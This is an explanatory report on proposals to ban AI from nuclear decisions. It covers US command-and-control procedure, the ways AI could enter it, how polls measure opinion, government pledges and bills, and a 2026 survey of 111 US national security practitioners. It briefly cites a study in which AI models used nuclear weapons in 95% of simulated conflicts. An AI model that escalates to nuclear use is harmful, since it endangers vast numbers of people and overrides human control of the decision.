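# Should governments ban AI from nuclear decisions? What opinion polls and expert surveys show

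## Nuclear command, launch authority and how surveys measure opinion

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, networks, people and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the orders. The United States is rebuilding much of its NC3, and military planners are working out how much artificial intelligence to include. Some people want governments to ban AI from any part in the decision to launch. Others would accept it in supporting roles, such as sorting warning data, as long as a person makes the decision. Pollsters and research institutes have asked the public and specialists related questions. The meaning of their results depends on which part of a nuclear decision the question covered and how the survey found its respondents.

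The steps below are those of the American system because outsiders can describe it in the most detail. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that NC3 remains opaque and varies considerably among nuclear-armed states.

### From warning to launch

The United States uses about 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems for NC3, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces how these systems work together, based partly on interviews with a former commander of US nuclear forces and a former Pentagon planner.

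If another country fires long-range missiles at the United States, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations process the data and send it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado; Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands the nuclear forces from Omaha; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Ground radars can pick up the missiles in flight roughly ten minutes after launch. Analysts want both signals because a fault that causes a false reading in an infrared sensor is unlikely to cause one in a radar.

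Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM then tell their commanders how confident they are that the attack is real. If confidence is high, officials open an emergency conference and bring in increasingly senior people until they reach the president. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably skip most of these intermediate steps. The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the options.

Planners work out those options in advance from guidance the president has approved, and lawyers review them. A military aide carries them in a briefcase, the "football," wherever the president goes. The president can pick one, ask STRATCOM to devise another if time allows, or wait. To give an order, the president reads out a code from a card called "the biscuit." The code proves to the command center that the caller is the president, but it does not unlock any weapon.

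The command center turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and can broadcast it within a minute. Launch crews check the codes in the message against codes in their own safes. For land-based missiles, five crews of two officers control each squadron of fifty, and each crew "votes" by turning its keys together. Two votes are enough to launch, so the missiles would still go if six of the ten officers refused. Land-based missiles can launch as little as two minutes after the order arrives and submarine missiles after about fifteen minutes, and nobody can recall or disarm them in flight.

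### Who decides, and how fast

In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear launch. A 1948 National Security Council paper gave the president this "sole authority", and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2024. Most Americans told pollsters in 2023 that this arrangement made them uncomfortable. The president can ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service brief *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces*, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order.

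Officers' legal duty to disobey an unlawful order is the main human check below the president, but it is narrow. Knight-Boyle points out that only the senior officers at the command center and the STRATCOM commander would know enough about the situation to object. A crew in an underground bunker receives a valid code without any context.

The time pressure comes from launch on warning, a posture of firing back after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. Missiles from Russian territory would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines near the US coast perhaps half that. Detection, assessment, the conference, the decision and the launch all have to fit inside that window. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. Since the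 radars may need ten minutes to detect the missiles, a president could have to decide based on satellite data alone.

The main argument for launching so quickly is that an attack could destroy land-based missiles in their fixed silos. Critics reply that warning systems fail. The United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and in 1983 a partly automated Soviet system, Oko, reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Defenders answer that prompt launch is only an option. They argue that the president can wait because submarines would probably survive a first strike, and that advisers would be slow to interpret an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack.

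Many nuclear decisions would not have to be made this quickly. The president might order first use in a regional war that has been going badly for weeks. Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force lieutenant general, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders might have days or weeks to deliberate in some scenarios and minutes in others. Survey respondents who picture a ten-minute emergency may well answer the same question about AI differently from those who picture a slow crisis.

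### Where AI could enter

AI could enter at five points in this sequence, and the objections to it differ from point to point.

Early warning is the first stage of a nuclear decision. Software can compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or flag a sensor whose readings look faulty. According to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. She adds that detecting a launch is different from judging whether it is a threat, which takes political and military context that AI may lack.

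Intelligence analysis also contributes to the same briefing, though less directly. AI can combine satellite images, intercepted signals and reports from human sources into one picture of what an adversary is doing. Much of this happens in conventional military systems outside NC3, and Shanahan worries that nuclear decision-makers may not know AI has shaped the information they see.

In planning, AI could help choose targets, match weapons to them and draft a list of options, either years ahead or during a crisis. In communications, it could verify identities and signals or keep links working under jamming. The launch decision is the choice to use a nuclear weapon, and an AI system would take it over if it launched without a presidential decision. In the earlier steps, AI provides decision support, which means it sorts data, classifies warnings or proposes options while a person chooses.

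Specialists disagree about how much AI is already used in nuclear command. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Three months earlier, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a summary of a one-day workshop with 30 specialists, had described AI as already present in early warning and signal processing. The two sources probably define AI differently. The workshop's definition included "classic" AI, meaning programs that follow hand-written rules, which the United States uses to merge warning data from several command centers. Shanahan was mainly concerned with newer systems that learn from data. If a survey question refers to "AI in nuclear command" without defining it, respondents have to choose a meaning themselves.

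The workshop participants also sorted the uses by risk, with maintenance and logistics at the safe end and planning, targeting and decision support at the dangerous end. They placed early warning among the lower-stakes uses, which is odd given that Su and colleagues treat false alarms and missed attacks as a central danger. The participants seem to have had existing rule-based software in mind, since they grew more concerned when the discussion turned to generative AI. They were most troubled by outputs meant to support a rapid decision with no time for a human check. Early warning under a launch-on-warning posture fits that description well.

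Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a further difficulty at every point before the launch order. A president who has eight minutes and a high-confidence automated assessment still makes the decision, at least formally. Su and colleagues add that AI systems have very few past nuclear crises to learn from, so the assessment could be stated with high confidence and still be badly founded.

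### What a survey percentage measures

Researchers use surveys to learn about a large group by questioning a small one, and how well this works depends mostly on how they choose the small group.

In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. For example, researchers might draw addresses at random from a near-complete list. Random selection makes it possible to calculate a margin of error. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) describes the margin as the range around a result within which the whole population's answer probably lies. Pollsters usually set it so that the range captures the true figure 95 times out of 100.

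Take a poll in which 75% of 2,200 randomly selected adults favor some proposal. For a simple random sample the margin is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the share and *n* the number of respondents. Here *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. Dividing by 2,200 gives about 0.0000852, and the square root of that is 0.0092. Multiplying by 1.96, the figure that corresponds to 95% confidence, gives 0.018. The margin is plus or minus 1.8 percentage points, so the share among all adults probably lies between 73.2% and 76.8%. Pollsters often quote the margin for a 50% result, where it is largest. In this poll that would be 2.1 points.

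The margin of error is wider for subgroups and for comparisons between results. For 200 people out of the 2,200, the margin on a 75% result grows to 6 points. A comparison includes the error in both figures, so if the pollster gives two random halves of the sample different wordings, the two results have to differ by about 3.6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Pollsters weight responses when a sample's makeup differs from the population's. If women are 51% of adults but 60% of respondents, each woman's answer counts as 0.85 of a response and each man's as about 1.23. This corrects the balance of the sexes but somewhat increases the margin of error. Weighting cannot correct for a trait the pollster did not measure, such as an unusual interest in technology.

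That limitation matters most for opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to take online surveys and whose answers the pollster weights to resemble the population. Nobody knows the chance that a given adult would join one, and Gallup notes that such panels leave out people without internet access and other groups that are hard to identify. Many opt-in polls still print a plus-or-minus figure, but it understates how wrong the headline number could be. Pew Research Center's *Variability of survey estimates* explains that this figure has to come from modeling assumptions because the respondents were not drawn at random. AAPOR says the margin of sampling error does not apply to opt-in samples, and the pollster Langer (2026), reviewing the research for AAPOR's annual conference, said they are less accurate than probability samples. Opt-in polls can still be informative, particularly for comparing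 two wordings that the pollster assigned at random within the panel.

In a purposive sample, researchers choose people for what they know or the positions they have held. The main expert survey on AI and nuclear use took this approach. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 111 practitioners, who ranged from former under secretaries in the US government to retired generals and admirals, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). The margin-of-error formula gives about 8 points for a 75% result from 111 people, but that figure is meaningless here because the formula assumes that respondents were drawn at random from a defined population. There is no list of all national security practitioners, and the 111 were not drawn at random. Another research team with other contacts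 might have got a quite different result, and no calculation from the 111 answers can show how different. The result is best read as a count of about 83 of these particular people who said yes.

How a pollster treats "don't know" answers can change a figure by more than sampling error does. Suppose 60% of respondents favor a proposal, 15% oppose it and 25% are unsure. Support is 60% of all respondents, but 80% if the pollster drops the unsure. Both figures are correct, and a press release can use either one. Many people may be unsure about a subject as remote from daily life as nuclear command, so from here on "support" means the share of all respondents unless otherwise noted.

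### Agreeing with a principle and wanting a ban

Even with a perfect sample, a survey measures opinion only on the question respondents were asked. Two kinds of question are common in this area. The first is whether something ought to be so, such as whether humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. The second is whether a government should prohibit something by law or treaty. Agreement with the first is norm endorsement, and agreement with the second is ban support.

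Supporting a ban is a stronger commitment than believing that a human should decide. Someone can firmly believe that a human should decide and still think that current practice already guarantees it, that a treaty would be impossible to verify, or that a badly drafted law would prohibit useful warning software. Shanahan, for example, insists that the launch decision must remain a human responsibility and welcomes the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi to that effect. But he also says that the goal is not to halt AI adoption, and he would keep outright prohibitions for cases where careful study shows that the combined effects are bad enough. A survey that covered only the principle of human control would miss most of his views on a ban.

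The principle is also vague. Su and colleagues found broad agreement among states on keeping human control over nuclear decisions, but those states have not yet defined which actions must stay under human oversight. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for future agreements to turn the principle into working safeguards. Poll respondents have thought about it for perhaps fifteen seconds, and they might take "humans should decide" to mean that the president gives the order, that people check every warning, or that the system uses no AI at all.

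Almost anyone who wants to ban AI from the launch decision also thinks humans should make that decision, but a person can hold that view without wanting a ban. If 90% of a sample agree that humans should decide, support for a ban could be anywhere from close to zero to about 90%, and only a question about a ban can narrow that range.

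## What a ban could cover and what form it could take

A proposal to "ban AI from nuclear decisions" could mean at least four rules, and a respondent who wants one of them may reject another. Each rule could take several forms, from a sentence in a summit statement to a binding treaty. The pledges, policies and bills that governments and legislators have already written show how much depends on the exact wording.

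### Four rules under one name

The narrowest rule is a launch-decision ban, which would keep AI out of the launch decision and allow it everywhere else in NC3.

A human-approval rule would cover more of NC3. AI could be used anywhere in the system, but it could not act until a person approved. For example, software might suggest raising the alert level of the bomber force, but an officer would have to order it. Read strictly, the rule would also cover small technical actions such as rerouting a message around a jammed link, where waiting for an operator could defeat the purpose of rerouting.

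A ban on AI advice would stop AI from recommending nuclear options or targets. A president could still see warning data that AI had processed, but people would have to draw up and rank the options.

A total ban would keep all AI out of NC3. If it defined AI to include the rule-based programs already in use, nuclear-armed states would have to replace software they have relied on for years. A ban on systems that learn from data would mostly stop newer projects, though some of those are probably already under way. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), by Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, notes that the commander of STRATCOM told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. Three months later, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, the defense analysts Scharre and Depp (2026)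 thought the Pentagon was giving nuclear operations lower priority in its adoption of AI, with work continuing in areas such as NC3 cybersecurity.

Anyone who wants no AI in NC3 must also want AI kept out of the launch decision, so a poll about the launch decision shows only the maximum possible support for a total ban. People who want a person to approve every action might still welcome AI-ranked options. Others might want to ban AI advice because they fear that a stressed president will defer to a machine, yet not care whether software reroutes messages.

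### Leaders' pledges

A pledge is quick to make and has no legal force. The best-known one dates from November 16, 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima. Both governments reported that the leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) called this a first agreement between the two powers, after months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks. But Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control on the US National Security Council, said on ChinaTalk's podcast *Nukes and AI* that he "wouldn't call it an agreement", only evidence that both countries had the same intent. The pledge covers the launch decision but not warning, planning or advice.

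Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, but accounts of what they agreed differ. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the Trump administration's term for AI, short for "super intelligence". He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). No written statement from the talks contained the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control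 of military SI*.

Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 sentence because it extends to conventional war. It is also weaker, at least on a literal reading, because a person can be "involved" in a decision that a machine makes, whereas "human control over the decision" implies that the person makes it. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the reported remarks, so they are not evidence that the Shenzhen talks produced a new nuclear pledge.

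### Executive policies

The main American policy is one sentence in the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. It commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for every step critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Chris McGuire, who worked on the issue at the White House and for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, said on the same podcast that when he proposed such a commitment in mid-2021, Pentagon officials wondered why anyone would hand AI the decision. He said the sentence got into the review almost because officials had "bigger fish to fry."

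The word "informing" makes the policy broad. Warnings and strike options inform a presidential decision, so the policy in effect requires human approval for the critical steps before a launch order as well as for the order itself. It allows any use of AI as long as a person stays in the loop. Britain and France adopted versions of it later in 2022, and the United States repeated it in its report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia's report to the same conference stated that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", which is too general to test against any particular system.

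Biden added a national security memorandum in October 2024. Nover reports that it prohibited using AI to get around existing launch protocols.

A new administration can change such policies without anyone else's approval. In February 2023 the State Department issued a political declaration on military AI that included nearly the same sentence about human control over nuclear decisions. Kimball points out that the current version omits that sentence.

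The UN General Assembly has asked for more policies of this type. Resolution 80/23, adopted on December 1, 2025, urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that NC3 systems containing AI will "remain subject to human control and oversight" and that "such systems will not autonomously ..." Like other General Assembly recommendations, the resolution is not binding on states. It also presupposes that some NC3 systems will contain AI, so a vote for it was not a vote for a total ban.

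### National laws and bills

Members of Congress have tried a funding ban, a statement of policy and a direct prohibition. Senator Edward Markey and three colleagues introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*, which would have denied federal money for using an autonomous weapons system without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to "select or engage targets" for a launch. The bill defined meaningful human control as human control of the selection and engagement of targets and of the "time, location, and manner of use."

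That definition is stricter than most pledges, since a president who only approved a machine's plan might not control the time, place and manner of each strike. The bill would still have allowed software to suggest targets for a person to choose from. The House version attracted 20 Democratic and 5 Republican co-sponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics tracker *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Congress never passed it, and AGORA (2023), a database of AI legislation, lists it as defunct.

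Congress enacted Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024. The section declares as US policy that AI efforts "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President." Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, contains no penalty, funding restriction or "shall not". Commentators still sometimes describe it as a prohibition. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), for example, lists it among laws and agreements "prohibiting fully autonomous nuclear decisions."

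In the same section, Congress said that AI could strengthen early-warning networks and make planning more efficient. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, from Encode, an advocacy group that helped draft the provision, likewise describes it as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications. Vaddi thinks the phrase "positive human actions" goes further than the posture review because it seems to require a human act from every commander who carries out an order, as well as from the president. That may be right, but the review also covers "executing" decisions. The clearer difference is that a president could drop the requirement from a posture review but not from a statute.

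Three proposals from 2026 would impose prohibitions. Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, introduced on March 17, would forbid the Department of Defense to use AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon." The defense secretary could waive the bill's limits on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time, but not the nuclear clause. That clause covers carrying out a launch but doesn't mention the decision to launch. A lawyer could argue that it would ban AI software that helps transmit a valid presidential order, but not an AI system that persuaded the president to give the order.

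Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of June 2 has the widest nuclear ban of the three. Her office describes an "absolute prohibition" on using AI to select nuclear targets or execute a launch, in *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026). The bill is still well short of a total ban, because it would allow other AI in nuclear command and control with written approval from an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before deployment.

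On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill for fiscal 2027 with a narrower ban. The draft would prohibit AI and autonomous systems from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon," but it leaves out Gillibrand's ban on targeting. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, traces most of the AI language to a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into its starting text. So a direct ban on AI launch decisions has had support from both parties in committee, at least as one clause in a much larger bill.

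It has not become law. A vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed on July 14. The House passed its own version on July 22. The committee-approved House text told the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons, but was less detailed and deferred more to the department. By mid-November, staff from both chambers were negotiating a compromise, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. If Congress does not finish by January 3, 2027, the bills expire and the new Democratic majorities start again. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee.

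### The empty part of the grid

No treaty prohibits any of the four uses of AI. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to commit, ideally in a binding agreement, to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, but he says the major military powers have generally resisted legally binding rules on military AI. The table compares existing measures with the rules they come closest to.

| What it would restrict | Leaders' pledge | Executive policy | National law | Binding treaty |
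|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI making the launch decision | Biden–Xi, November 2024 | US memorandum, October 2024; policies the UN General Assembly urged in December 2025 | Block Nuclear Launch bill, 2023 (defunct); Slotkin bill, March 2026 (not enacted); Senate committee text, June 2026 (not enacted) | None |
| AI acting in NC3 without human approval | None specific to nuclear weapons; Trump–Xi, November 2026, concerned "major military actions" | US posture review, 2022, and the similar British and French policies | Section 1638 (enacted as a policy statement, covers execution of presidential decisions) | None |
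| AI recommending options or targets | None | None | Gillibrand bill, June 2026 (not enacted, covers target selection) | None |
| Any AI in NC3 | None | None | None | None |

Official measures are mostly in the top two rows. A respondent who favors a total ban wants something none of these governments has adopted, while one who favors a ban on AI in launch decisions may believe, with some reason, that such a ban already exists. Both could give the same answer to a vaguely worded question.

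### Three hard cases

#### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if a surprise attack killed its leaders. Accounts differ on details but generally agree on the sequence. In a crisis, senior officials would switch the system on. It would monitor Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions and check whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, launch authority would pass to a small crew in a protected bunker. The crew could fire rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

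On this account, people took the final step, so a launch-decision ban might allow Perimeter. A human-approval rule would be harder to satisfy, because a program determined that the crew no longer needed an order from Moscow. A defender could reply that the leaders approved the transfer in advance when they switched the system on. Even if there were no crew and the rockets launched automatically, the same defender could say that humans had decided earlier, subject to conditions the machine would check. Most people would probably not call that a human decision, but few of the measures above settle the point explicitly.

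How a law defines "AI" is a separate problem. Perimeter dates from the 1980s and followed fixed rules, so a ban might miss it if the law defined AI as systems that learn from data. Markey's bill would have avoided this problem because it applied to autonomous weapons systems whatever technology they used, although someone would still have had to show that Perimeter as a whole was one weapons system.

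#### A warning classifier with minutes to spare

In a 2023 commentary for the European Leadership Network, a think tank, Alice Saltini describes a fictional war over Taiwan in 2029. The United States relies on a deep-learning system that was trained on synthetic data and has correctly identified every test launch so far. The system reports a salvo of missiles from Chinese submarines. A human operator reviews the finding but has no time for further checks, and the United States launches a counterattack. The system has mistaken a routine submarine drill, combined with odd atmospheric conditions, for a missile launch.

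A person decides to launch in this story, so the Biden–Xi sentence, Slotkin's bill and the Senate committee text would all allow this use of AI. The posture review would probably allow it too, because the operator was in the loop. A ban on AI advice would not have stopped it, because the system classified a signal without recommending anything. Of the four rules, only a total ban would have prohibited the classifier.

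Saltini wrote the scenario to make a point, and it shows what could happen, not how likely it is. But the time pressure is real. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that maneuvering hypersonic weapons could leave less than ten minutes to verify an attack and respond. Advocates of AI in early warning see the same pressure as a reason to use it, and Vaddi suggests that faster detection might give a president more time to decide. Whether AI would help or harm the decision depends on how often the classifier is wrong and whether anyone could tell. Test launches are poor evidence of how it would perform in a real attack.

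#### A system that ranks strike options

In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, uses a hypothetical war with China to argue for AI advice. In it, the United States is considering destroying a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. A model of Chinese leaders and forces might estimate a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. After a Chinese nuclear attack, a commander could ask the model which retaliatory options were most likely to end the war. Peters says commanders should treat the model's output as one input among several.

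The Senate committee text and Slotkin's bill would allow this. Gillibrand's bill might not, depending on whether ranking a list of targets counts as selecting them. The percentages in Peters's example show why somebody might want to ban AI advice. They are invented for illustration, but a real model's output would look just as precise, even with little evidence behind it. Even a president who studied the ranking carefully might not know which options the model had left out.

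Vaddi raises a related difficulty about where a launch decision ends. A president might approve a broad option to destroy another country's nuclear forces, and autonomous systems already in the region would then find and strike the individual targets. The United States has no such nuclear delivery systems now, but if it built them, a president could authorize an attack without approving each strike.

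### How far should a ban reach?

McGuire argues that a ban should cover the decision to cross from peace or conventional war into nuclear war. He calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because AI will be hugely useful for early warning and detection. After the first use of nuclear weapons, he expects commanders to delegate many decisions, possibly including later decisions to use them. He says he would probably also accept a bright line against fully autonomous nuclear delivery systems for the foreseeable future. The Senate committee's wording is stricter on launch decisions because it covers "any" decision to launch "a nuclear weapon", including those after the first.

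Saltini wants a much wider restriction, a moratorium on putting neural networks into critical NC3 systems, ideally observed by all nine nuclear-armed states until developers can explain the models' outputs and fix their weaknesses. Her reasons apply to decision support as much as to launch. Nobody can trace how a neural network reached its warning, an adversary could tamper with its training data, and developers have very few real attacks to train it on. Better models might be easier to explain, but developers would still have few real attacks to train them on. She cites as a precedent the 1992 American moratorium on nuclear tests, which gave scientists time to develop alternatives such as computer simulation and made it easier for the United States to support a test-ban treaty.

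Kimball's position is between the two. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, partly because states have no way to hold each other to it. He would tolerate AI in early warning if it had no physical connection to launch authority. He would bar AI from choosing targets for nuclear war plans and from devising new strike options during a war ("adaptive targeting"). He also wants command systems to include automated "firebreaks" that would block any escalation without human approval.

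Both sides of the debate over AI in nuclear planning quote Shanahan. Peters cites his judgment that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good, but argues for using AI in planning. Kimball argues for restrictions on AI in planning, citing Shanahan's warning that it may give leaders "false confidence" in their information. Both readings are fair, since Shanahan wants case-by-case limits. McGuire, Peters, Kimball and Saltini would presumably all agree that a human must decide on nuclear use, but disagree about almost all uses of AI in the half hour before that decision.

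Their disagreement is largely about whether AI advice improves a human decision or quietly replaces it. Peters thinks that if models predict an adversary's reactions better than people can, it would be "irresponsible not to use them." His argument depends mostly on that condition. He also argues for keeping the decision with humans, citing a King's College London study in which AI models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated conflicts. That finding seems at least as relevant to whether those models should rank options. But the study is weak evidence either way, because the models chose actions for a country rather than forecasting an opponent's response, and Vaddi notes that designers sometimes set up war games so that nuclear use is likely.

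A few writers have argued for more automation than any of these experts would accept. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed in the online magazine *War on the Rocks* that the United States build its own "dead hand", an AI-based system that would direct a response according to decisions leaders had made beforehand. They feared that faster and stealthier missiles would leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and give an order. The Senate committee's text would probably forbid such a system, although the system's supporters could argue, as Perimeter's could, that humans had already made the decision.

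McGuire argues that Moscow automated because it did not trust its own people to carry out a launch order, whereas American crews train to obey a valid one and the United States has planned extensively for the loss of its leaders. He concludes that automation would add substantial risk for very little benefit. This is a good answer to worries about disobedience or a decapitating strike, but it does not fully answer the worry about time. McGuire says only that the president would face "a very stressful few minutes" and that the existing system can handle it, which Lowther and McGiffin doubted.

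The stronger reply is that surviving submarines would let a president wait, but this depends on the submarines staying hidden. McGuire is "profoundly worried" that AI will make them findable and would not bet on them staying hidden even for the next five to ten years. Vaddi does not think this is close to happening. If McGuire is right, pressure to retaliate faster would grow, and automating the decision he most wants to leave to a human would become more appealing.

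## What 111 national security practitioners said in 2026

In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed 111 current and former officials, military officers and outside experts about AI and national security. Of these, 96% agreed that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. IST did not ask whether a government should ban AI from that decision by law, and respondents were much more divided on its other nuclear questions.

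### How IST found its respondents

The survey grew out of the AI Risk Barometer, a project that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) started in October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has published a call to prohibit superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree it is safe, supported the work. The aims listed in *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (IST, 2025) mostly concern very advanced AI: when it might arrive, how people could lose control of it and how much risk policymakers would accept. Nuclear command was a small part of the questionnaire, although IST had already published a technical primer on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025).

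IST wrote the questions between January and March 2026 with advice from the Forecasting Research Institute, where two of the survey report's four authors work. IST collected answers from April 30 to July 15. The survey had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes, and everyone who finished could claim $150. Sixteen people answered in interviews and the other 95 online.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent 350 invitations and got 111 completed surveys, a response rate of about 32%. They found people through their professional networks and asked them to suggest others. They do not specify whether the 350 include the people suggested. If not, the true rate was lower.

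Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the result a convenience sample, meaning the people they could reach. It is also a purposive sample, because IST looked for particular expertise. The 239 or more people who did not finish may have been busy, wary of their employers or uninterested in AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accept that the sample probably overrepresents people who see AI as an important policy issue and who care about the risks IST works on. In the foreword, however, Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, describe the sample size as "designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased in either direction." Sample size cannot ensure that, because 500 people drawn from the same networks would have had the same slant.

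The survey's main strength is its respondents' experience. About 87% work or have worked for the US government. Within this group, the median length of service is ten years, and nearly a quarter served for 20 years or more. Of those with government experience, 47% had worked in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department, 33% in White House offices such as the National Security Council and 13% in the Energy Department, which includes the national laboratories. Bridget Williams, a co-author, said at the launch event that her institute had found such people very difficult to reach in the past (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). All of the respondents were based in the United States, so their answers don't show what people in Moscow, Beijing or London think.

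As a group, the practitioners were not hostile to AI. In AI development, 38% wanted an even balance between speed and safety, 32% leaned toward safety and 29% toward speed. Only 2% thought AI offered the US military no significant opportunities. If IST's networks made the sample more cautious, the effect on these questions was not large.

Data cleaning had no effect on the nuclear results. Most of the problems in the data were in forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive, and 17 people gave those dates in an impossible order. Seven people chose "unsure" or a similar option alongside a real answer, and IST left their responses unchanged. The percentages leave out anyone who skipped a question, which matters for the smaller groups below. IST ran no formal statistical tests.

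### Seven red lines, from 96% to 52%

A red line is a use of AI that people say should never be allowed, whatever its benefits. IST reported results for seven possible red lines, two of which concern nuclear weapons. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages, assuming all 111 people answered.

| Red line | Share | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, not AI, should make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% | 107 |
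| AI should not autonomously control NC3 systems | 89% | 99 |
| AI should not autonomously start military actions that could escalate a conflict between states | 70% | 78 |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% | 74 |
| No autonomous operational escalation | 65% | 72 |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorization | 56% | 62 |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% | 58 |

The 19-point drop after the second row suggests that respondents were not endorsing every restriction offered. Far more of them supported a restriction on nuclear use than on lethal force in general, where 49 did not endorse requiring human authorization. Many national security professionals evidently regard nuclear weapons as a special case, so the 96% is not a good measure of their views on military AI as a whole.

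Responses to the two nuclear items differ by only about eight people, but the gap may reflect a difference in what the items cover. The statement on nuclear use concerns the launch decision, while the statement on NC3 is closer to a rule requiring human approval across the whole system. The phrase "autonomously control" is also vague. Some respondents may have taken it to rule out any unapproved action by software, while others may have read "control" as control of the weapons and seen no difference between the two statements.

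IST reported no red line against AI recommending strike options, or against using AI in NC3 at all. Specialists disagree more about these two prohibitions than about any other rule a nuclear AI ban could contain.

### Did respondents rate the statements or tick a list?

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this result in two ways. In the text, they write that 96% "agreed" with the statement on nuclear use, which suggests that respondents accepted or rejected each statement in turn. In the chart caption, they describe the percentages as the share who "would propose each given red-line", which suggests that respondents ticked the ones they wanted from a list.

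Respondents more likely chose from a list than rated items on a scale. Most of the survey's questions asked people to select one or several options, and the captions usually mention scores when a question used a scale. The report does not include the questionnaire, so this is an inference.

The question format makes little difference to the 96%. If respondents picked statements from a list, 107 people deliberately ticked this one, so the figure does not come from a habit of agreeing with whatever a researcher proposes. If they rated each statement, that habit may have added a few points, but a very large majority would still have agreed.

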